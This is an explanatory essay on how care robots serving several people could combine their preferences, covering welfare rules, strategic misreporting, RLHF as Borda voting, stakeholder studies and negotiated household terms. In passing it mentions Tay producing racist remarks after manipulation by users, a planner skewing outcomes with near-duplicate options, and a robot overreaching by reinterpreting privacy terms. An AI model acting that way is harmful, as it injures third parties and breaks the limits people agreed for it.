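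In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and others in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016.

Suppose a care robot plays music at night for a woman who sleeps badly, and it initially assigns equal probability to her wanting the music loud or soft. Someone who wants it loud turns the dial up on 80% of nights, and someone who wants it soft does so by mistake on 20%. With these invented numbers, the robot should become 80% confident that she wants it loud if she turns the dial up once, and 94% confident if she does so again the next night. The robot's score is the same as hers, so it gains nothing by resisting when she turns the music down.

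What the robot should conclude from one action depends on how she behaves in general. If she knows the robot is learning, she may turn the dial further than she likes to make her point, and the robot should then interpret the same movement differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

Most early versions had about ten possible goals or fewer and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid. The environment in *AssistanceZero* allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Changing preferences are still a problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but only along a path fixed before the game begins. It proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. A care robot could easily run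 into those limits because its own actions can change what a person wants. For example, if it plays music every night, the woman may become unable to sleep without it.

### Three people and a loudspeaker

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the game to a robot that acts for several people. (Russell is one of the authors.) Each person *h* has a private reward function *R_h*, which scores outcomes and which the robot cannot see. The robot watches everybody act, estimates their rewards, and tries to maximise

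*W*(*R*₁, …, *R_N*),

where *W* is a social welfare function, a rule for combining *N* people's scores into one. Everyone the designer includes becomes a principal, even a neighbour who has never touched the robot.

Suppose the woman has a night carer, and a neighbour who sleeps on the other side of her bedroom wall. At two in the morning, the robot can play music through its loudspeaker, use a quiet speaker beside her pillow, or stay silent. The table gives each person's utility (an invented number for how good each option is for them) and three ways to combine the numbers.

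| | User | Night carer | Neighbour | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | 10 | 4 | 1 | **15** | 40 | 1 |
| Quiet speaker | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 | **84** | 3 |
| Silence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The sum supports using the loudspeaker. Compared with silence, it raises the user's score by 6 points and lowers the neighbour's by 3. It doesn't affect the sum that one person gets all the benefit and another all the harm.

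The product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare, is higher with the quiet speaker. Proportional changes matter when utilities are multiplied, and switching from the loudspeaker to the quiet speaker reduces the user's utility by less than a third while tripling the neighbour's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the product is higher when everyone gets 2.

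The maximin rule ranks options only by the utility of whoever does worst, so it selects silence, even though the quiet speaker would raise the user's utility by 3 points and lower the neighbour's by only 1. The rule also works badly when someone is miserable for reasons unrelated to the robot. If the carer had a migraine and her utility was 0.5 whatever happened, all three options would tie and the neighbour's sleep would not affect the choice.

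All three rules compare only the options they are given. Headphones might score 9 for the user and 4 for each of the others, and would then easily win on both the sum and the product. It may therefore be more useful for the robot to identify headphones as an option than to have the right formula.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same for everybody. Doubling the neighbour's scores to 2, 6 and 8 would make the quiet speaker win by 17 to 16, even though his night would be exactly the same. Someone therefore has to decide how much of his lost sleep equals a given amount of the user's pleasure, and no measurement settles this.

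Fickinger and colleagues deal with this in part of their work by assuming that each person's utilities add up to the same total. If each score in the table is divided by that person's total, the quiet speaker wins with 1.04, ahead of silence at 1.02 and the loudspeaker at 0.93. The assumption stops anyone from dominating just by having bigger numbers, but it also hides real differences in need. If music is all that keeps the user from hours of panic, her panic counts for no more than the neighbour's irritation.

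The product avoids this comparison, because doubling the neighbour's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. It does need a baseline, an outcome that counts as zero for each person. If the neighbour's zero were five points lower, his scores would be 6, 8 and 9, and the loudspeaker would win by 240 to 224. If silence were everyone's baseline, both kinds of music would leave the neighbour below zero. The product rule usually excludes options that leave anyone below the baseline, so the robot would stay silent.

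The product can therefore support any of the three options. Silence is a natural baseline if the neighbour is entitled to a quiet night, but less so if he moved in above a bar. Researchers on side effects had the same difficulty in defining "worse off". Someone has to decide who is entitled to what before applying the formula, although the people concerned could settle that among themselves.

Using maximin requires comparing how well off people are overall. Here that means assuming that the neighbour at 3 really is worse off than the user at 4, which is hard to know when the neighbour is behind a wall.

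### Extra weight for the assigned user

The robot is more a part of the user's life than the neighbour's, so a designer may want to give the user's preferences extra weight. With the sum, she gets her favourite option, the loudspeaker, even without extra weight, and it wins unless her weight falls below two-thirds. With the product, scaling up her utility doesn't change which option wins, because it raises every option's score in the same proportion. The designer would have to include her utility in the product more than once. Including it three times would still select the quiet speaker, but four times would select the loudspeaker.

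Voting rules normally satisfy anonymity: the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, accept that AI developers may have reasons to drop it, for example if some evaluators have more experience. Another possible reason is that the robot was assigned to one of the people affected. This is a good reason to give the user's preferences more weight when choosing songs, which concerns almost only the user, but a poor one when setting the volume, because other people can hear the music through the wall.

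One weight can't do both jobs, for much the same reason one weight couldn't make Russell's robot wait its turn and then cook dinner. It would be better to limit the noise at night and let the user choose within the limit. If the limit kept the neighbour at 3 points or above, the user would choose the quiet speaker, and nobody would have to compare her points with his except to set the limit.

### When exaggeration pays

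The discussion so far assumes that the robot knows everyone's true utilities. In practice it has to rely on what people say and do, and they have a reason to mislead it. In an ordinary assistance game, the person and the robot have the same goal. When the robot acts for several people, its goal is the best combined result, but each person wants the best result for themselves.

If the neighbour claims that the quiet speaker is worth 5 to him when it is really worth 3, the quiet speaker's total rises to 16, beating the loudspeaker's 15. He gets 3 points instead of the 1 he would have got by being honest. The user could respond by claiming 12 for the loudspeaker, and after a few rounds the numbers would have very little to do with their real preferences.

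The other rules are no safer from misreporting. Under the product rule, the neighbour can get silence by claiming that the quiet speaker is worth only 2 to him, which lowers its score to 56. Under maximin, people can gain by claiming to be miserable. If the user says that the quiet speaker and silence are each worth 0.5 to her, the loudspeaker wins with a lowest score of 1.

People can also exaggerate through their behaviour, as when a neighbour bangs on the wall at the faintest sound. Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a robot that learned from two people's movements. The second person did best by moving honestly when the two people's interests overlapped, but did better by taking a route they would not have chosen alone when the two wanted quite different things. A computer could work out such a route very quickly, so designers can't count on manipulation being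 too difficult.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a property a designer would want, which is that each person does at least as well on average by being honest as by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median has this property in some settings. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 when two others give it 6. She can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

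A robot could set its volume to the median of the levels people request. If the user asks for 60 decibels, the carer for 40 and the neighbour for none, it would play at 40, and the user couldn't raise that by asking for 90. But the carer's request then decides the volume, even though the carer doesn't mind either way. The method also assumes that people like a volume less the further it is from their favourite. That isn't true of someone who enjoys clear music and tolerates silence but hates a faint mumble.

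### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two famous results can make the whole project look hopeless. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required that:

- the rule work for any set of individual rankings;
- the group ranking be complete and consistent;
- the group rank A above B if everyone does;
- the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two.

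The only rules that meet all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. For Conitzer and colleagues, the main lesson is that designers should relax the last requirement. That leaves several sensible methods, but they can give different results. In one example with 23 voters, three well-known methods each put a different option first.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to the night-music table, because the table contains more than rankings. Rankings alone would show that the user and the neighbour rank the options in opposite orders and that the carer is indifferent, but not whose preference was stronger. Using numbers avoids the theorem only if different people's scales can be compared, for example through comparable units or a shared baseline, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find these.

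According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule can select any of at least three options, and people might have any preferences, then either one person dictates the result or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. It doesn't follow that people will gain often, that they will know enough about the others to try, or that the damage will be large. The theorem doesn't rule out honest voting between just two options, such as music and silence.

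A robot that only obeyed its user would make her the dictator, but it would meet all the other conditions in both theorems. The neighbour couldn't manipulate it because it would ignore him. Resistance to manipulation is therefore a weak reason to approve of a rule.

Gibbard later extended his result to rules that involve chance. One such rule that gives neither the user nor the neighbour a reason to lie about their preferences is to draw lots between them each night and let the winner decide. She would average 7 points and he would average 2.5. The quiet speaker would also give her 7 and would give him 3, but neither of them would choose it if they won the draw.

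Payments can also make people honest. One standard scheme charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. When the neighbour's false claim changes the result from the loudspeaker to the quiet speaker, the user loses 3 points, so the neighbour pays 3 to gain 2. If points are worth the same money to everyone, he is better off telling the truth. Fickinger and colleagues exclude payments from their setting. That seems right for neighbours who share a bedroom wall, since few people would accept a bill for objecting to noise at night, and a rich user could afford to keep a poor neighbour awake.

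### Living with what one asks for

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from actions that affect the people who perform them. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, call such arrangements "collegial". Each person tries to maximise

*β* × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot then does).

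If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, honesty is provably best whenever *β* is greater than *M*. In the simplest case, with a single choice, a person who pretends to prefer a worse option loses at least *β* points during the demonstration, and the robot's later choice can't be worth more than *M*.

With the night-music scores, *M* is 10, so a person's demonstration would have to matter more than ten times as much to them as what the robot does afterwards. In one simulation, the strategic person became honest only when *β* was above about 100. Smaller values of *β* still help. In a simple vote among three people with three options, making the demonstration matter as much to a voter as the robot's choice reduces the share of preferences that the voter could profitably misrepresent from a third to a ninth.

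They apply the idea to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist remarks within a day. They suggest this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

The conditions fit a care robot poorly. A household might spend a week teaching a robot that then serves it for five years, which makes *β* very small. A robot that kept learning would do better, because it could treat every night as another demonstration. But the neighbour doesn't control the speaker, so he can demonstrate his preferences only by complaining. If he gives up sleep to knock on the door at two in the morning, the robot can reasonably take his complaint seriously. Tapping an app in bed takes almost no effort, so it is weaker evidence of how much the noise bothers him. But a rule that counted only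 complaints that took effort would exclude a neighbour too frail to walk to the door.

Even if everyone is perfectly honest about their preferences, the robot may not learn which option is best. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people whose scores for three actions are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it because each prefers another action. Nobody would demonstrate the quiet speaker either, since it is nobody's favourite. They show that a robot helping one person who always acts on her preferences can learn her favourite and repeat it without loss, but with several people its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts.

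Their solution is a scheme of shared control in which the robot carries out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so people work down their lists. An option gets 1 point when someone picks it in the first round, half a point in the second and a third of a point in the third. The robot then either gives every option an equal chance or draws one with a probability proportional to its points. For the user and the neighbour, the loudspeaker and silence each have about a 35% chance, and the quiet speaker has about 30%. The scheme has a mathematical guarantee about how bad the total can be in the worst case, but here the quiet speaker, which is the compromise, is the least likely result.

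### Voting rules inside trained models

Many AI models already combine people's preferences, though their developers may not think of it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

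Broadly acceptable options tend to score well, which could help the quiet speaker. But if the user and the neighbour always picked the option they liked better, their choices would split evenly on every pair of options, and all three options would tie. With only one comparison from each person, a developer can't distinguish a group that hardly cares from one that is bitterly divided. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to recover the spread of preferences and apply any of the welfare rules.

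Borda scores can also change when options are near-duplicates of each other. Conitzer and colleagues explain this kind of problem with a group choosing a restaurant by simple vote, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split their votes and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A robot's planner could similarly skew the result by generating a dozen ways to play music and only one way to stay silent.

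Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. This can happen because the model has to score every answer with the same limited set of parameters, so fitting most comparisons well can lead it to get others wrong. The proof does not show how common this is.

### Robots with more than one user

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) have a robot weigh people's reasons instead of adding up utilities. In their example, the robot gives an older person a frailty test, something goes wrong, and the patient and the carer disagree about whether to repeat it. Each reason starts with a strength between 0 and 1, and supports or attacks an option or another reason.

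In one example, the carer gives two reasons to repeat the test, and the patient gives one against it, that he is short of time. All three reasons start at 0.5, and repeating the test wins by 0.6 to 0.4. When the patient then loses his balance, the robot adds a reason about the risk of falling, and the result becomes 0.505 to 0.495 against repeating the test.

Civit and colleagues tested every combination of reasons in their model. The robot repeated the test in 13.4% of 262,144 combinations when the carer wanted to repeat it and the patient didn't, and in 1.6% of 128 combinations when only the patient wanted to. So when the two disagree, the robot mostly stops, largely because of the falling risk. The percentages don't predict how often this would happen in practice, because real combinations are not equally common and the researchers have not tried the method in a live dispute. A bias towards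 stopping is sensible for a balance test but may not suit other disputes.

The method lets anyone look up which reasons decided the matter. But the carer in the example won at first because she had two reasons and the patient had one, so the method may favour articulate people over those who struggle to explain themselves. People can also exaggerate. In another example, the carer rates her own reason at 0.9 because she is busy, and lowering that rating to 0.6 reverses the decision. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a way to detect manipulation. They also warn that giving more weight to carers' medical expertise could reduce patients' autonomy.

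*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, September 2026) presents a framework for robots that act without waiting for a request. Such a robot tries to increase the value of what its user achieves, minus the effort it takes, compared with what would have happened without the robot. The main version has one user, and other people appear only in that user's "hidden state", along with hunger and fatigue. A neighbour therefore matters only if he affects what the user wants.

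In an appendix, Patel and Chernova say a robot with several users would have to learn each person's values and probably follow some order of authority. They add that family, carers, doctors and the law may also impose constraints, and call choosing between these and the user's preferences "a genuine ethical problem". Their experiments don't test such conflicts.

The experiments show that testing a method against people's past behavior can be misleading. Two earlier methods scored above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers compared their choices with a fixed record of what people had done. When a simulated user could respond to the robot, the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002, and the weaker method created far more work than it saved. Patel and Chernova's own method saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions. People competing for a robot's help would presumably adapt in more complicated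 ways, so a test against fixed preferences could be even more misleading.

Their robot learns partly from whether the user leaves its work in place or undoes it. If it started the music each night without being asked, she could switch the music off. The neighbour can't undo anything in her flat, so the data would not include his objection.

### Who is counted

If the robot doesn't know about the neighbour, the loudspeaker beats the quiet speaker by 14 to 11 on the sum and by 40 to 28 on the product, and maximin gives a three-way tie. Leaving one person out matters more here than the choice of formula. The number of people also matters, since a second neighbour with the same preferences would make the quiet speaker win on the sum.

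A robot can't ask everyone within earshot what they prefer, and filming the building to find them would create a worse problem. It could instead assume that someone is asleep behind every shared wall and use typical preferences for that person. Sometimes the flat would be empty and the music would be quieter than necessary, but that is a small loss. An app for complaints would give real neighbours a say, but one person may take part under several names, a problem Conitzer and colleagues point out in online voting.

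Other people are present but can't say what they want. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for those whose preferences are hard to elicit, such as small children. A user with advanced dementia may also need one. Her daughter is the obvious choice, but if the daughter sleeps in the next room, she has her own reasons to ask for the robot to be quiet.

A robot can't reliably learn what people prefer just by watching their behaviour. An assistance game assumes that the person knows her own goal and acts on it, at least roughly. But a woman who can't reach the volume dial will leave it untouched, just as she would if she were happy with the volume. Before a robot treats inaction as contentment, it needs to know whether the person could have acted. If she couldn't, a frown or a turned head may be better evidence of what she wants than the untouched dial.

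Some preferences arguably shouldn't count in full even when the robot knows them perfectly. Suppose the user plays Turkish songs, and the neighbour dislikes hearing the language so much that any music is worth 0 to him. Both musical options have a product of zero, so the product rule selects silence. Maximin does too, so either rule gives his prejudice a veto. The sum still selects the loudspeaker, but only because the user's enjoyment is large enough. Harsanyi's proposal to leave out malicious preferences may not cover the neighbour, since he wants her music to stop but doesn't want her to suffer.

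The robot could count only certain interests, such as sleep, and estimate a neighbour's loss from the sound level at the wall. He would then be protected from Turkish songs as much as from equally loud Bach. The robot should also exclude the user's prejudices. If she rated her night carers by skin colour, giving her preferences extra weight would make the robot's decisions more prejudiced.

Filtering preferences this way gives a lot of power to whoever designs the filter. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that someone could remove inconvenient opinions under the guise of correcting people's feedback for psychological biases. A company could, for example, dismiss complaints about its robot's motor as prejudice against machines. Publishing the list of interests the robot counts would at least let the neighbour see that motor noise wasn't on it.

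## Agreeing the robot's terms before it arrives

The neighbour could learn from a published list that motor noise doesn't count, but he would have had no say in leaving it out. The people around a care robot could instead agree on terms for it before anyone switches it on. They would need terms that each of them can accept, perhaps for different reasons, but they wouldn't have to measure how much each of them minds the noise. Some participants in the ACCOMPANY focus groups imagined that the user had made such an agreement, and held her to it.

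### Terms that each person could accept

Contractualism is the view that the right principles are those people would agree to under fair conditions. The fair social process that Gabriel and colleagues look to belongs to this tradition. Gabriel had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that theorists should look for fair principles for AI rather than the true moral ones.

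Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two popular alternatives: that AI should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties. For example, Marie's robot films her flat while a nurse dresses her leg ulcers. If Marie wants it to keep filming and the nurse wants it to stop, the robot can't do what both intend. It can't help both of them either, and they disagree about whether the video is harmful.

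Gabriel and Keeling's other criticism is that both alternatives neglect the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to people who are affected by it but never asked for it. "Marie wanted it" explains why the robot films the nurse, but it gives the nurse no reason to accept being filmed. This is another reason they prefer principles from a fair process, which they expect to give fuller guidance and to vary with the context.

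The criticism is convincing, but the proposal depends heavily on what "fair" means. A meeting in Marie's living room, with her daughter chairing and the nurse's manager listening, would count as a process but might not be fair.

An agreement protects individuals better than adding up everyone's benefits and harms does, because a large benefit to Marie can't simply outweigh the nurse's objection. But one stubborn person can block the agreement. Some contractualists therefore ask whether anyone could *reasonably* reject the terms. A neighbour probably couldn't reasonably reject them just because the robot makes some sound.

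### Bargaining without a meeting

A robot can't gather everyone to negotiate each time a visitor arrives. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest ways to approximate an agreement that take less effort. They define a contract as an arrangement people join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than with their best alternative.

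The most expensive method is for the people concerned to negotiate in person. A cheaper one is for the AI system to simulate the negotiation, using what it knows about each person. It could also ask what would happen if everybody followed the same rule, which would quickly rule out Russell's queue-jumping robots. The cheapest method is to follow a rule that stores the result of an earlier agreement. The system picks the method with the highest expected value of

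(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

The product is calculated as in the night-music example, starting from what each person would have without an agreement. A simulated negotiation is worth running only if it is expected to improve the result by more than it costs. This rule is sensible, but it requires comparing the company's computing bill with the nurse's privacy. If the company decided how much each counts, it would be tempted to choose weights that let its robots run fewer simulations.

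Levine and colleagues developed their prompts on 130 cases that an AI agent might face, then tested the idea on four language models with another 240. In half of the test cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent might need a protected file from a research collaborator it can't reach. In the other half, breaking the rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker.

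All the models were nearly perfect when only the rule-breaker stood to gain. When everyone stood to gain, models that reasoned from rules did badly, while those that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. Choosing a method first helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and treated the outcome of an ideal bargain as the right answer, so the high scores are evidence that models can reason this way, but not that the reasoning is morally correct. The test also leaves out a common conflict around care robots, where the user gains a lot and someone else loses a little.

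They also want personal AI systems to be "reasonably steerable", so that a user can't direct one to harm others severely or permanently. That would stop a robot from helping with an assault, but it might not stop one from filming a nurse, so a household would still need its own terms.

### Who has a say

One obvious answer is that the robot's owner sets its terms. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll on this by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, with 325 responses. In one scenario, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, asks a care robot for a drink although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is 42, severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for unhealthy food against his doctor's advice.

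More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if someone else owned it. But respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion, but the size of the shift is still interesting. Respondents may have assumed that a patient who accepts a hospital's robot also accepts the hospital's conditions. Ownership would then be a sign of an agreement, and the terms of that agreement would matter more than who paid.

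The poll is about owners and patients, and Emma's drink mainly affects Emma. Owning the robot would not give her any more right to have it film her cleaner. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor program the robot together. That would work for decisions about the drink, but it would give the cleaner no say about being filmed.

Experts could write the terms instead. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that principles for an AI system can come either from moral theory or from asking everyone affected. According to CERTAIN's summary, the paper concludes that neither is enough and recommends combining expert judgement, public participation and institutional safeguards. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) explains that participation can produce results that people accept but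 that are morally unacceptable. For example, a family could agree unanimously on a rule that humiliates the cleaner. In the paper's method, participants name the values behind each option, explain their reasons and then rank the options again. This might help the family notice the problem, provided the cleaner takes part.

People also don't need an equal say in everything. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Marie would have nearly all the say over her meals, and the nurse would have a strong claim over video of herself. The manufacturer, which would also like the video, would have a much weaker claim to it.

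### What people asked for in a Swiss nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk them there. The 23 participants were eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. Zhong and Schmiedel also ran two focus groups, and the residents' group saw a real robot demonstrate some of the interactions.

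The study identified 22 values. Participants mentioned competence most often, but their disagreements are more useful for writing terms:

- Everyone accepted that a resident may refuse therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first.
- Some residents wanted to walk back alone. Caregivers worried about accidents, and looking for a missing resident takes time away from the others.
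- All three relatives disliked the idea of giving the robot information about a resident's family.
- Residents expected their conversations with the robot to stay confidential, but caregivers wanted to hear about physical and psychological problems.

Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot accept a resident's refusal and notify the staff. It should discuss personal topics only if the resident raises them, and avoid sensitive ones such as family. If she seems unwell, it should ask her before telling a caregiver. These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them, and combining them can have odd results. If a resident skipped therapy because she felt ill, the robot would report her absence without asking her but would need her permission to say why.

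The relatives' objection is a good reason to invite third parties, since a resident might never think of her stories about her son as his private information. Users may also accept limits on their own priority. One resident thought it fairer for the robot to help other people during a therapy session than to wait outside.

The sample was small and came from one home. Zhong and Schmiedel recruited the bystanders from people who attended an information session about the project, so they already knew something about it.

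### Turning values into movement

Even if everyone agrees that a robot should be considerate, an engineer still has to program that behaviour. In his Delft master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tried to do this for a Tiago robot that would carry goods along hospital and care-home corridors. He worked at a Dutch robotics company and drew on interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, who understood the same care values differently.

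Landuyt began with an existing method for designing care robots around values such as attentiveness. The method goes straight from describing the robot to evaluating it, with no step for building it. He argues that the standard software's priorities fill this gap. For example, a navigation program that minimises travel time will put speed first, whatever the caregivers asked for.

He linked the values to things a robot can measure or control. Safety can become a minimum distance from people, for instance half a metre, and responsiveness becomes smooth movement. Twenty times a second, the software compares 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and scores each one:

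cost = *w*₁ × (failure to approach the goal) + *w*₂ × (risk of collision) + *w*₃ × (social cost).

The social cost rises sharply if the robot switches sides after starting to pass someone, so people can see early which way it is going.

The three weights are also terms that affect everyone in the corridor. A higher *w*₃ makes the robot easier to walk past but may make Ruth wait longer for her water. Ruth and Edith could reasonably have views on this trade-off, but neither would know the number exists.

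Landuyt then had 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compare the robot's behaviour in different scenarios. They judged the same behaviour differently depending on the care setting, which is a strong reason not to fix the weights at the factory. He recommends a co-creation tool with adjustable parameters, which seems right if residents can watch the robot pass somebody under two different parameter values and choose between them. The groups he consulted did not include relatives or visitors, who also use the corridors.

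### Terms for Marie's flat

Here is one possible agreement for Marie's household. She, her daughter, her nurse, a friend and the neighbour across the landing have discussed it with someone from the local council. (The meeting and the terms are invented.)

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Visitors | The robot tells everyone who comes in what it records and who can see it. It doesn't pass on what they say. |
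| Recording | When friends visit, it watches for falls and cries for help, and deletes everything after ten minutes. It keeps video of nursing visits for three weeks, and only a safeguarding officer can open it, after a complaint or an unexplained injury. Nobody may use the robot's log to time the nurse. |
| Emergencies | If anyone in the flat or on the landing is in danger, it calls for help, whatever Marie has told it. It may use other people's belongings only to save a life, and Marie replaces them. |
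| Refusal | Marie can turn down any prompt. The robot gives a reason once and then stops. It refuses to steal, deceive visitors or help anyone hurt somebody, but still helps with everything else. |
| Appeal | Anyone affected can complain to a named council officer, who can suspend a term the same day and must give reasons within two weeks. The terms expire after six months unless everyone renews them. |

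Marie gives up some control and gets a robot that her visitors can accept. The nurse agrees to a camera, and in return the family can't browse the video and her agency can't use the robot to check her hours. The neighbour has to put up with a machine on the landing, but it will call an ambulance if his small daughter falls there.

### If Marie develops dementia

Two years later, Marie has dementia. She refuses her antibiotics because she thinks they are poison, and she wants the robot to stop spying on her. The refusal term worked when she understood the risk, but now the robot would explain once and then let an infection spread.

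The agreement should have included a further step, such as telling the nurse after two missed doses. Marie could have agreed to that while she still understood it. Her earlier consent is a good reason to phone the nurse, but a much weaker reason to make her swallow a tablet she is afraid of. Her present distress still matters, so if the camera frightens her, a motion sensor may be enough.

The expiry date also means that the nurse could lose her protection against the log if Marie can no longer renew the agreement. It would be better if only the permissions expired. The robot would lose its permission to film, but it would still have to call for help and refuse to steal. A representative other than the daughter could then agree to new permissions on Marie's behalf.

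The robot shouldn't decide when Marie has lost the ability to consent. The nurse or the daughter could ask for a review, and a doctor could assess Marie.

### A neighbour who never agreed

The neighbour agrees to let the robot play music until midnight, then moves out. The woman who moves in has never seen the agreement, and she has a baby who sleeps on the other side of the wall from the robot.

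Levine and colleagues think an exception to a town's ban on noise after ten at night is justified for a New Year's Eve party if everyone nearby has accepted an invitation and agreed to the noise. Their reason is that the rule was only a rough substitute for the neighbours' agreement. By the same reasoning, the exception should end when someone who hasn't agreed moves in. The robot should then go back to the building's ordinary quiet hours until the new neighbour says otherwise.

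Every protection should apply to her immediately, because the protections cover anyone affected, not just the people at the meeting. Her silence shouldn't count as permission for anything else.

The product formula works badly for her. If she can at best be no worse off than without the robot, even the best terms score zero, so the formula doesn't rank them above mediocre ones. It works better to ask whether she could reasonably reject the terms. She could reject music at midnight, but probably not a faint hum at noon that lets Marie live at home.

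### A nurse who needs the job

The nurse accepted the camera, but she might have accepted almost anything. Suppose the family had wanted to watch every visit live. Give the nurse 0 points for being out of work, 8 for working under a live camera, 9 for her job before the robot came, and 10 for working with the robot under the agreed terms, since it saves her some fetching. The family gains 6 points from live video and 4 from the agreed terms. (These numbers are invented.)

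If she would lose her job by refusing, live video scores 8 × 6 = 48 and the agreed terms score 10 × 4 = 40, so live video ranks higher. If the baseline is her old job instead, live video leaves her one point worse off and is ruled out. The more she fears losing her job, the worse the terms can be while still appearing to benefit her.

Levine and colleagues exclude coercion, which would cover a manager who threatens to dismiss the nurse but may not cover a nurse who knows without being told that complaining is unwise. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of the theory that centres on impartial deliberation. One way to be impartial is to choose the terms without knowing whether you will be Marie, her daughter or the nurse. Few people would choose live video under those conditions. In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences,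 Gabriel also argues that justice requires particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off.

These are good standards for judging the terms, but they don't give the nurse more power at the meeting. A union could negotiate minimum terms for all the agency's nurses, so that no single nurse has to object. The council officer should also accept complaints without revealing who made them, though in a flat with one nurse the family will probably guess.

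### A case the terms don't cover

Marie's friend collapses in the kitchen. The robot calls an ambulance, and the paramedic asks whether she has taken anything. The robot saw her swallow tablets four minutes ago, so it still has the video. But the terms bar it from repeating what visitors say and don't cover what it sees them do.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't determine how to apply them in a particular case, so alignment also has to cover how a system interprets them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds a similar gap in AI training, where the people who compare a model's answers have to decide which principle matters more. It calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and argues that current methods leave too much of it unexamined. Longer terms for the robot would help with tablets but would still leave something else out.

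The robot can ask what the term is for. The term protects the friend's privacy, and she would almost certainly want the paramedic to know about the tablets, so a simulated negotiation would give the right answer here. It could also go wrong, for example if the robot decided that the friend would really want Marie's daughter to know about her son's drinking, so that the daughter could help.

A reasonable limit is that the robot may depart from a term only in an emergency, for the benefit of the person the term protects, and when it can't ask her. This allows it to tell the paramedic about the tablets but not the daughter about the son. It should also tell the friend afterwards what it disclosed, so that she can complain if it guessed wrong.
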